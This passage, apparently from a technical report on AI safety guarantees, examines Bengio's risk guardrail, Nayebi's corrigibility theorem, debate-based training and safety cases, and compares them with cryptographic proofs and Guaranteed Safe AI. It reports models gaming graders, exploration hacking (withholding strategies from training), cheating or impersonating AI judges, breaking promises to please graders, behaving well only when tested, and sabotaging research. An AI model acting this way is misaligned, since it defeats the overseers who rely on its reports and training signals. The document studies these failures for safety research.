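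One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. Both fit the data about harm equally well as long as the records are accurate, so more data will not favour the right one. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories and could then block tampering with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

The computation is harder than ordinary Bayesian inference because the guardrail has to find the most alarming plausible theory for every proposed action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do the inference and the search. But if the search misses that theory, the resulting number is too low to serve as an upper bound. They also ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and they do not yet have a correction for such errors.

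### Nayebi's corrigibility theorem

A corrigible agent lets people shut it down or change it without resisting or manipulating them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that an agent will be corrigible if its reward has a particular structure. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five separate scores.

| Score, by priority | What the theorem measures | Suggested measurement for a language model |
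|---|---|---|
| Deference | Whether the agent waits for approval before acting | Probability of the marker that ends its output |
| Switch access | Any change in the chance that the off switch works | Estimated influence on whether the switch stays reachable |
| Truthfulness | Whether every statement is true of the actual situation | Accuracy checked against retrieved documents |
| Low impact | How far an action changes the ability to reach other goals | Distance between the network's internal states |
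| Task reward | Usefulness, within fixed limits | An ordinary reward learned from feedback |

The gaps between the weights must be large enough that no gain in a lower-ranked score can make up for a loss of safety. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1, weights of 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1 are enough in the most favourable case. Acting without approval then loses the agent 20 points, more than it could gain from all the other scores. So the best policy in a single round is always to propose an action and wait.

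For a learned reward and an imperfect planner, the same weights give

Pr[failure in one round] ≤ planning error + 4 × reward error.

Failure here means acting without approval, shutting down without being asked, lying or doing something irreversible. Even with a perfect planner, a 1% limit on failure requires a reward error of at most 0.0025 points. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the largest error in any situation. A test set can estimate the average error, but it can't rule out a large error in some situation.

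The theorem for several rounds has a condition that rules out most practical uses. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest possible total score and the discount factor γ is how much a reward counts if it arrives one round later. The third margin is at most the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. Developers usually set γ close to 1, since a useful agent has to take later rounds into account. Widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, can't satisfy the condition because B grows along with the weights.

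Even with γ below 1/9, the bound soon becomes vacuous because it multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. Over ten rounds, this multiplier exceeds 400 million. The guarantee of overall benefit to humans holds only if the worst-case task reward equals its theoretical maximum and the error is zero. These limits may come from the proof technique, since the safety scores depend mostly on the current round. A better proof might avoid them, but for now only the single-round guarantee is useful.

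According to Nayebi, the standard methods of training language models on feedback merge all norms into one learned score. A model trained that way does not have the required structure, even if its developers wrote honesty and obedience into their instructions. The row for the reward should read "different" unless the developers can document the five scores and their weights.

An assessor can tell even without the documents that many deployed agents don't follow the policy in the theorem. The theorem's agent waits for approval before every action, whereas a coding agent may edit files for an hour on its own. Its operators could require approval for each action, which would restore part of the deference the theorem describes. But enforcing that rule through the surrounding software would not give the agent a reason to keep its off switch working or to tell the truth when it asks for approval.

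## Assessing guarantees for training by debate

Requiring approval before every action helps only if the approver can tell a good proposal from a bad one. This is hard when an AI system produces something that people can't easily check, such as a long research paper or a large change to a program. Rewarding such a system correctly during training is just as hard. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, both systems should learn to argue for the truth.

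Theorists model debate as a zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. They prove which answers win when the players are good enough, so an assessor also has to ask whether training produces such players.

### Checking one step of a long argument

The original theory gave both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, required instead that the honest debater win with little more work than solving the problem takes. Take any question that someone could answer by following instructions for T steps, some of which call for a human judgement on a text of length l. The theorem states that there is a debate protocol in which

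- the honest debater's work grows like T log T
- the verifier's work grows like l log T
- the number of human judgements stays constant, however large T is
- the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In this protocol, one debater writes out every step of the work, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. An honest critic can find a false step by redoing the work, and there are none to find if the author is honest.

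A second theorem treats human judgements as random, since people often disagree. The paper's example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. When the first debater excludes a study, it has to estimate the probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw in the study, say 3/4. If the second debater objects, raters examine the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

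Small errors in such estimates could add up over many steps. The theorem therefore assumes that, for some limit K, if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K², and the honest debater wins at least 3/5 of the time. A majority vote over about 130 debates would reduce the chance of a wrong result to 1%.

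A constant number of judgements can still be too many to collect. The published protocol settles an objection by collecting 192d² ln 100 judgements of the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. Even with K = 1, this is about 20 million judgements. A more careful analysis could surely reduce that number, and the constants already differ in the version of the theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in Lean. But developers would have to calculate it for their own system before relying on the theorem.

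The theorem also requires a complete argument that people could check step by step, even though they will check very little of it. For a large software change, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that use a single AI system, with no opponent, for the same kind of computation.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

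Recursive debate avoids writing out the full argument. One debater splits its claim into a few subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the first debater splits that one in turn. This repeats until only a small claim remains for the judge to decide.

Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime. A number that is not prime has a divisor no larger than its square root, which here is about 92.9, so the debater offers four subclaims:

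- no number from 2 to 24 divides 8,633
- no number from 25 to 47 divides it
- no number from 48 to 70 divides it
- no number from 71 to 92 divides it.

In fact 8,633 is 89 × 97, so the first three subclaims are true and the last is false. The opponent disputes the last subclaim, follows the splits down to 89, and wins when the judge does a single division, 8,633 ÷ 89.

If 8,633 is replaced with the product of two secret 300-digit primes, a standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but neither can find a factor. The opponent knows that one of the subclaims is false but can only guess which, so after many rounds of splitting, the false claim almost always survives. This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither has the computing power to locate it. The problem appeared in Beth Barnes's debate experiments in 2020.

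### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's task so that it no longer has to find the flaw. The prover answers the question and defends its answer, while the estimator only assigns probabilities. After the prover has answered and the estimator has given a first estimate, each round goes as follows:

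1. The prover states whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. If these probabilities contradict the earlier one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains. If they contradict it in the other direction, the prover loses.
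4. The prover chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The prover also earns a reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first estimate.

In the large-number example, suppose the prover claims that the number is prime. The estimator assigns this claim a probability of 0, so the prover misses the reward for its answer. The estimator also estimates that exactly one of the four subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with its first estimate and gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. For simplicity, suppose a judge can check whichever subclaim the prover picks. If the prover picks at random and claims that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 once in four, so its average gain from obfuscation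 is zero.

A prover that could recognise true subclaims would do better. But the proof allows the estimator to query the prover, so the estimator can use the same ability to correct its probabilities.

The price is that an honest prover needs an argument that can survive some doubt about its parts. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors coincide,

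Pr[the conclusion is wrong] ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose the claim is that most of nine studies support a drug, and six do. At least two of the six would have to fail to overturn the claim. The expected number of failures among the six is at most 6ε, so the probability of two or more is at most 3ε, and ρ = 3. By contrast, an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 1,000. Splitting the argument in half ten times doesn't lower ρ, because ρ is 2 at each level and the factors multiply to 1,024.

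Without stability, a dishonest estimator could hide a large error by spreading it over many subclaims. The protocol then rejects the prover's argument, even a correct one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safe because a false argument still can't win on average, but rejecting correct arguments makes the protocol unsuitable for long deductions. They suggest having the debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the rest.

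### What equilibrium requires

If the debate has d levels, an honest prover with a stable argument gets an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. For any other prover there is an estimator that limits the payoff to

Pr[the prover's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small allowance that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover therefore loses by answering wrongly.

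The theorem about equilibrium concerns a game in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. At every approximate equilibrium of this game, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. Its conditions become clearer with numbers. Take three levels of claims like the one about the nine studies, so that ρ = 3 and ρ^(d+1) = 81, and let ε = 0.01. The theorem then guarantees more than 95% correct answers if

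- both players are within 1/8,100 of the best payoff they could get
- the prover can correctly answer every subclaim on all but one in 8,100 questions
- the argument is stable on all but one in 8,100 questions.

The theorem therefore guarantees that the prover answers correctly 95% of the time only if the prover is able to answer 99.99% of questions correctly, including subclaims. The theorem assumes this ability and concerns the prover's incentive to use it.

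The estimator also needs a great deal of computation, because it has to represent the probabilities of all 2^q combinations of subclaims. Up to a constant factor, the proof's bound for one debate is

q × 2^(3q) × n × d³/η²

queries to the prover, where n is the length of the question. For the nine-study example this is about 2 × 10¹⁸ × n. With only two subclaims per split and ρ = 2, it is still about 9 billion × n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant, and for a fixed q the cost is indeed polynomial. As with a loose reduction, the figures may come from the proof technique, and a trained network might estimate well with far less work. At these sizes, though, the theorem doesn't establish that an affordable estimator exists.

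The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find the estimator. It constructs the estimator by correcting its probabilities against the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run this procedure because computing those answers takes exponential time.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability through conditional probabilities, and three researchers who then joined as authors fixed the theorem by using the separate probability of each subclaim instead. Anyone citing the theorem should cite the July 2026 version.

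### From equilibrium to a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer could use such a theorem. The sketch comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and it concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked experimental results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The argument has four claims:

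1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit ε during deployment.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the first claim, a developer would need a proof that efficient equilibrium players exist and evidence that training found them. Rewards levelling off would not be enough evidence, because the model might be exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues write that they do not know how to rule this out and call it a major gap.

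The second claim compares debate with a process that examines every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on each branch. This process would take too much computation to run. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process itself is mostly right. Both steps can fail. A prover could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and judges who see only the final subclaims would miss it. Protocols that question independent copies of a debater can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include such questioning.

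The step from training to deployment relies on never stopping the training. Debates continue to score everything the agent does, and the developers update the model after every k decisions. If h is the largest loss that one decision can cause, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most on the order of

hk√T + hε′T.

The first term covers drift as conditions change, and its share per decision shrinks over time. The second is the loss from errors that remain at equilibrium, and it keeps growing. So the argument works only when stakes are low, meaning hk is small and a few bad decisions can't do much damage.

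Even then, an average error rate doesn't limit the errors in a particular run. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, ε is 1%, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. If errors are independent, about 0.3% of runs contain 20 or more errors. But a system that makes 20 errors in every second run and none in the others has the same error rate, and half of its runs could contain sabotage. Resetting the data centre stops errors from building up across runs, but they can still cluster within one. Buhl and colleagues add a final check, in which a paper has to pass several debates before anyone uses it. This helps if the debates don't all miss the same kinds of error.

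### The filled table for debate

The table compares the 2026 version of the equilibrium theorem with the hypothetical deployment that Buhl and colleagues propose (right-hand column).

| Part of the guarantee | Theorem about prover-estimator debate | Proposed deployment | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: players | Both very close to their best payoff | Language models after a finite training run | Different |
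| System: estimator | Computing power exponential in q | A model that developers can afford to train | Different |
| System: questions | Prover has a stable argument for almost all | Open-ended research questions | Different |
| Property | Correct answers to most questions | No successful sabotage | Different |
| Environment | One fixed distribution of questions | Questions that change as research advances | Different |
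| Assumption: judge | Human judgement defines the right answer | Models imitating people who make mistakes | Different |
| Bound | More than 1 − 5ε correct | No measured value of ε | Different |

Continued training addresses the environment row, and the low-stakes argument addresses the property row. The judge and player rows have the most evidence so far.

### Judges who make systematic errors

The theorems define a correct answer as the one that follows from the human judgements, so the judge can't be wrong. Real judges make systematic errors, which more debates can't average out. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed how to handle judges who are wrong about some set of questions as an open problem.

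Earlier experiments gave mixed results. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. It had not helped when debaters and judges had the same or nearly the same information, which is closer to a case where the AI is simply more capable than its judge.

Results from 2026 are still divided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests exactly this case, using code and logic problems on which the debater always outperforms the judge when each works alone. It finds that debate does better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI system. The scoring gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, because judges in consultancy tend to agree with whatever they hear.

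*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found no difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. In one setting with 190 judgements, the judge's accuracy fell from 85% before the debate to 79% afterwards, though a drop of this size could be due to chance. In a more informative test, some judges were given a correct belief beforehand and others a false one. Debate raised the accuracy of the first group by 2 to 8 percentage points and lowered that of the second by 5 to 9. It strengthened whatever the judge already believed, and the two effects cancelled out in the overall average.

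This matters for the safety case because Buhl and colleagues plan to use models that simulate human judges. If people correct themselves through debate and the models simulating them don't, trials with human judges will overstate the accuracy of the system that developers train. An assessor should ask for results from the actual judge model, reported separately for questions it first got right and those it first got wrong.

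These experiments also did not train models against the judge. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) cites studies in which models trained against AI judges learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or fooled the judge by impersonating it.

### Whether training reaches the intended equilibrium

There is little direct evidence that ordinary training would find the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues cite a proof that equilibria of this type are easy to compute for games small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence because debate between language models is far too large to write out that way. KataGo gives a reason to doubt that training would find the equilibrium, since it learned through self-play and researchers were still able to train an opponent that beat it.

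Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar test for debate, in which developers freeze the prover and train the estimator further. If the prover's payoff falls substantially, training had not reached equilibrium. If the payoff stays level, that is some evidence that training had reached equilibrium, though the further-trained estimator may also have missed a weakness.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that developers can judge the success of training by the prover's average payoff. This works only if the estimator is close to its best, because with a weak estimator a dishonest prover can get as high a payoff as an honest one. Developers must also measure the average precisely, since the relevant differences in the nine-study example are about 1/8,100. If payoffs typically varied by 0.5 from one debate to the next, that precision would require about 16 million debates, each ending in a human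 judgement.

Reinforcement learning may also produce players that seek the judge's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

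| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though more clearly in some tests than in others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), posted on LessWrong in December, reports an attempt to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. It found no such effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect may not occur in all models.

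Seeking the judge's approval is in itself compatible with the debate theorems, which assume that players maximise their payoff, for whatever reason. If the judge is right and always present, a model that optimises only for winning will answer honestly. Problems arise when the judge is wrong, because such a model will then say what the judge wrongly believes, or when no judge is scoring. The plan to keep debating and retraining during deployment is a sensible response to the second problem but does not address the first.

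*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to study why training favours some traits. Under this equation, a trait spreads if it tends to accompany success, even if nothing rewards the trait itself. Suppose half of all arguments are written in a confident tone, and these win 60% of debates while the others win 40%. If each round of training reproduces arguments in proportion to their wins, the odds of a confident tone grow by half every round. After ten rounds, 98% of arguments are confident. Real training is more complicated, but a debate judge could easily spread a style of arguing this way without anyone intending it.

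Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for identifying and measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works on one kind of task increases reward only on that task, while working out what the grader rewards helps on every task. In this model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward becomes dominant if training is varied enough. Debate training would cover a wide range of questions under the same kind of judge, so if the hypothesis is right, the training would favour models that work out what the judge rewards.

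### How far empirical evidence can fill the gap

Buhl and colleagues argue that if the system performs well enough in training, it is approximately aligned. They call this argument an asymptotic guarantee. They present it as one part of a safety case, to be combined with tests of the system's behaviour or evidence from its internal workings, and they hope that independent arguments can make up for each other's flaws. They also state that the techniques of 2025 are not enough to turn their sketch into a strong argument.

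This is the right way to use the theorem, but behavioural tests are less independent of it than they seem. A model that has learned to please graders will argue for false answers that the debate judge believes, and it will also behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues warn that good scores on alignment tests can't distinguish such a model from an aligned one. Suppose the debate argument has a 10% chance of failing, and the tests would miss a failure 10% of the time. If these are independent, the chance of an undetected failure is 1%. If a learned tendency to please graders causes both, it could be close to 10%.

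Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's incentive to look good would add more. Examples include tests that change the model's beliefs about its grader and tests that freeze the prover while training a new estimator. They could show that a particular run ended far from the equilibrium. Good results from both still wouldn't supply the missing value of ε, so for now a developer can use the theorem as a reason to choose one training method over another, but not to state an error rate.

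## Judging how much assurance remains

A developer who cannot state an error rate still has to decide whether to run the system. To do so, they need to estimate the chance of failure, taking into account both the theorem and the differences between the simplified system and the deployed one.

### Two ways to fail

A bound limits the chance of failure only if the theorem applies to the deployed system. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula for combining the two possibilities. Let X be the failure, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound and fits the system. Then

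P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The theorem's bound limits only P(X | A). Suppose it is 10⁻⁹, the theorem has a 5% chance of not applying, and the risk in that case is 10%. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005,

or 0.5%, which is five million times the bound. A better bound would make no visible difference:

| Improvement | Total chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
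| Bound falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² | 0.5% |
| Chance that the theorem does not apply falls from 5% to 1% | 0.1% |
| Risk in that case falls from 10% to 2% | 0.1% |

The priorities change when the bound is weak. If a theorem allows 5% wrong answers and the other numbers stay the same, the total is 5.25%, nearly all of it from the bound.

When an estimate is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher, so Ord and colleagues reject the objection that doubts about an argument could just as well mean the true risk is lower. They also apply their formula to their own paper. Their method raises the estimate in their opening example from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, and someone who gives the method only a 10% chance of being right should still arrive at about 10⁻⁷.

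The chance that an argument is unsound is hard to estimate, but it is rarely tiny. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis has about 30 steps, and if each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

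Tegmark and Bostrom did find a flaw in the argument, five years after the collider started running. The analysis had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, even lower than the original. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so when a theorem does not apply, the risk may still be well below 100%.

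For many of the systems in the earlier sections, including the original Falcon and a bare image classifier, P(not A) is 1 because no known theorem covers them. The total is then the risk without the theorem, which the assessor has to estimate from other evidence, such as failed attacks, tests and experience with similar systems.

### What cryptographers think their proofs are worth

Cryptographers have argued about the value of their proofs since 2004, when Koblitz and Menezes first posted a criticism of them. The *Journal of Cryptology* printed it in 2007, and *Editor’s Note* (2007) placed it in a new category, "position papers", and mentioned that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. Later that year Koblitz made similar arguments to mathematicians in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007) records reply letters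 from the cryptographers Goldreich, Barak, Katz and Krawczyk.

Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs make designers precise and let testers concentrate on attacks that the theorem doesn't exclude. Attackers can narrow their search in the same way. But Koblitz and Menezes also list ten major security proofs that turned out to contain errors, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences. The error in the proof for OAEP, a padding method for RSA, went unnoticed for seven years. OCB2, an encryption scheme published in 2004, became an international standard in 2009, and practical attacks on it appeared only in 2018.

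One of their smaller examples shows that a single mismatch between a proof and its definition of security can allow a forgery. To check many RSA signatures at once, a verifier can multiply them together, raise the product to the public exponent e, and compare the result with the product of the message hashes. The proof assumed that the messages were all different, but the definition of security did not require this. Suppose e = 3. An attacker multiplies one genuine signature by h(M′), the hash of a message M′ that nobody signed, and adds three copies of M′, each with the number 1 as its signature. Both sides of the check gain a factor of h(M′)³, so the verifier accepts M′.

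Koblitz and Menezes blame the errors mainly on conference deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read. Some of their opponents share the worry. Bellare and Rogaway, two of the main developers of practical security proofs, wrote that "our field may be approaching a crisis of rigor".

A scheme may still be secure even if its proof contains an error. Koblitz and Menezes distinguish four outcomes: someone repairs the proof, someone proves a weaker result, only an informal argument survives, or an attack shows that the theorem is false. They advise assuming the last outcome until someone shows otherwise. Their examples include proofs that researchers soon repaired and schemes that turned out to be completely insecure.

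Goldreich (2006) replies in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that rigour matters more in cryptography than anywhere else. A bridge engineer can study normal conditions, but an attacker will look for conditions that the designer of a cryptographic scheme never imagined, so intuition is a poor guide. Goldreich sees mistakes in proofs as a reason to apply the method more carefully, and adds that schemes designed by intuition have failed far more often.

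Neither side gives the numbers needed to settle this. Koblitz and Menezes count faulty proofs but not sound ones, and Goldreich gives no count of either kind of scheme. An assessor can conclude from Koblitz and Menezes's list that a few years without a reported error are weak evidence that a proof is sound, but can't use the list to calculate an error rate.

Goldreich's second argument is that when a scheme has been proved secure, a designer may conjecture that a slightly different scheme is secure too, but should not count the proof as support. Goldreich accuses Koblitz and Menezes of making this inference because the change looks unimportant, even when it removes a bit that the only known proof relies on. The complaint fits the signature scheme by Katz and Wang, where a single extra bit removes almost all of the loss. Problems that look alike can differ enormously in difficulty. For example,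 computers factor polynomials quickly, but nobody has published a fast method for factoring large integers.

This rule is right for deciding what someone may claim to have proved, but it seems too strict for estimating risk, because small changes differ in what they affect. In Bluetooth, leaving out the y-coordinates let an intruder alter them unnoticed. The reused salt in Falcon rarely matters, and nobody has turned it into an attack. An assessor can reasonably treat the Falcon change as less worrying, as long as they present this as a judgement.

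Goldreich also blames some failures on bad definitions rather than bad proofs. For example, some texts defined an encryption scheme as secure if nobody could work out the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets that definition. *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) describes a system designer whose formula was supposed to show that an operating system had no leaks. When the formula turned out to be a theorem of set theory, true of any function, the designer was unembarrassed and said that they would have to find another formula to prove.

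### The record in favour of proofs

Damgård points to an old standard for RSA encryption that had no reduction to the RSA problem. Bleichenbacher broke it in 1998 by studying error messages, without any progress on the RSA problem. Damgård argues that any efficient reduction, even a loose one, would have ruled this out. That is true if the attacker in the proof's model can see the error messages, but in the 2001 proof for TLS the attacker could not.

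Proofs can also give engineers a usable number. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, describes a result for CBC-MAC, a widely used method of computing authentication codes with a block cipher. If an attacker sees the codes of q messages of m blocks each, and a block has n bits, the chance of a forgery exceeds the insecurity of the cipher by at most

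2m²q²/2ⁿ.

For a billion one-kilobyte messages and the cipher AES, q is about 2³⁰, m is 2⁶ and n is 128, so the limit is 2⁻⁵⁵. The theorem requires all the messages to have the same length, which an engineer can check.

In Rogaway's other success, theorists closed the gap by changing the theorem to match what people were doing. In 1997 Rogaway and three colleagues had defined secure shared-key encryption as secrecy alone. But engineers assumed that encryption would also expose tampering, needed to protect message headers that had to stay readable, and often failed to supply good random numbers. Between 2000 and 2006 Rogaway and others worked out a new definition, authenticated encryption, which covers all of this and replaces the random numbers with a value that need not be random but must not repeat.

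TLS 1.3 allows only authenticated encryption, and Rogaway expected this to end the long series of attacks on how the protocol encrypts traffic. Researchers also analysed drafts of TLS 1.3 while its designers could still change them, and produced a machine-checked proof of its cryptography. Koblitz and Menezes report that this work still missed an attack, which Drucker and Gueron found in 2019. The attack deceives a client about whom it is talking to when the connection starts from a key the two sides already share. Drucker and Gueron traced the attack to gaps in the published analyses.

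Attempts at a proof can be valuable even when they fail. Gajland and colleagues discovered that Falcon's retries were a problem for its security argument by trying to write the argument down. Anthropic's project with Theorem likewise led to bug fixes in some libraries.

### What carries over to AI

Cryptographers can usually deploy the scheme they proved secure. Falcon+ takes almost no extra computing time, and Rogaway notes that OCB, an authenticated encryption scheme, runs nearly as fast as a basic mode that doesn't protect against tampering. People also wrote every step of these schemes, so they know where to make a change that a proof requires.

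Theorems about the software around a trained network are the most likely to hold for the deployed system, because developers control that software. It might be a vote over noisy copies of an input, a rule for choosing among 100 samples, or a program that checks an action before it takes effect. Developers can't insert the exact Bayesian update that a theorem requires into the network itself, because training adjusts billions of weights together. Randomised smoothing and best-of-n have usable guarantees because their proofs treat the network as a black box.

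The assumptions differ as well. Damgård wants them to be simple, natural and well studied, and Goldreich prefers simple ones because they are easier to judge. Mathematicians have attacked the RSA problem for almost fifty years, and they were still surprised in December 2026. "Training reaches an approximate equilibrium of the debate game" is a much more complicated assumption, and few people have tried to refute it. A refutation would also be harder to recognise, because a training run that missed its equilibrium may look like a success, whereas anyone can check a claimed factorisation with one multiplication.

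The third difference is how much capability the modified algorithm gives up. Alignment researchers sometimes compare three levels of capability. The highest is that of a system trained purely to be capable. The next is what an alignment method could achieve in theory. This may be lower if the method keeps a system's reasoning within what people can follow, because some powerful strategies may use concepts that people can't grasp. The lowest is what the method achieves in practice, since human feedback is expensive and the most efficient training methods may not suit the alignment method. Researchers call the difference between the last two levels the theory-practice gap.

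Both shortfalls give developers a reason to drop the modified algorithm, especially if their competitors do without it. Certifying one image by randomised smoothing took nearly two minutes in 2019, and few products can tolerate that delay. A developer who then deploys the unmodified system raises P(not A) to 1, however good the theorem is.

A safe system may not have to match its unrestricted rivals at everything. If it is much better than people at alignment research, it could help close the gap. But this depends on timing, because an unrestricted system of similar ability could spend the same time improving AI capabilities, which is probably the easier task.

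### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of designs that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, checks the actions an AI system proposes without requiring proofs about the system's weights. A world model describes how the relevant part of the world might respond to an action, and a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier allows an action only if there is a proof that, under the world model, the action meets the specification, or meets it with a stated probability.

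Critics with experience of formal verification object that proofs are about symbols, whereas accidents happen in the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

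The critics think the most important threats are far too complicated to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The critics also ask how the owner of a DNA synthesis machine could know that it matches the machine described in the proof, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Here too the deployed system may differ from the proved one, and mathematics cannot rule that out.

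Supporters reply that a model can give safe limits instead of exact predictions, such as a guarantee that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. To rule out viruses that can infect people, they suggest refusing to make any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies. Another proposal avoids biological prediction by having the machine make only sequences on a list that experts have approved. The proof then covers only the check against the list.

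They also propose watching the running system and switching to a simple backup controller when observations depart from the model. The proof then needs to cover only the next few steps, showing that the backup could still bring the system back to safety. Some critics like such monitors but find it odd to need them alongside a guarantee. By the risk formula, however, when the bound is strong, nearly all the risk comes from cases where the theorem does not apply, and a monitor reduces the harm in those cases.

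Supporters and critics disagree partly about scope. Supporters concede that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can specify safety for open-ended conversation, but recommend it for electricity grids, supply chains and software. Critics argue that even for software, a proof can show that a program does what its owner wants, but showing that it harms nothing else is much harder. A series of ordinary-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, and to rule this out, the specification would have to describe that database too.

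The projects of autumn 2026 showed that supporters were right to expect AI to soon make proofs easy to produce. But critics had already agreed that AI would probably help with proofs, and had argued that the difficulty lay in the model and the specification. The new proofs are about code, where the model is a description of a processor. For now, the case for Guaranteed Safe AI is strong where engineers can list everything the system can do, as with an approved list of DNA sequences, but weak where the specification has to describe people.

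### Where a proof moves the risk

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why tests can't replace such proofs. "This program never fails" is a claim about every input, so no list of passed tests establishes it unless the list is complete. "This statement has a proof" needs only one example. A proof of safety therefore achieves something that testing can't, but it moves the remaining risk to four places:

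- the soundness of the verifier, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs
- the consistency of the theory in which the proof takes place
- the adequacy of the mathematical definitions, including the specification
- the adequacy of the schema, which links the parts of the model to the deployed system.

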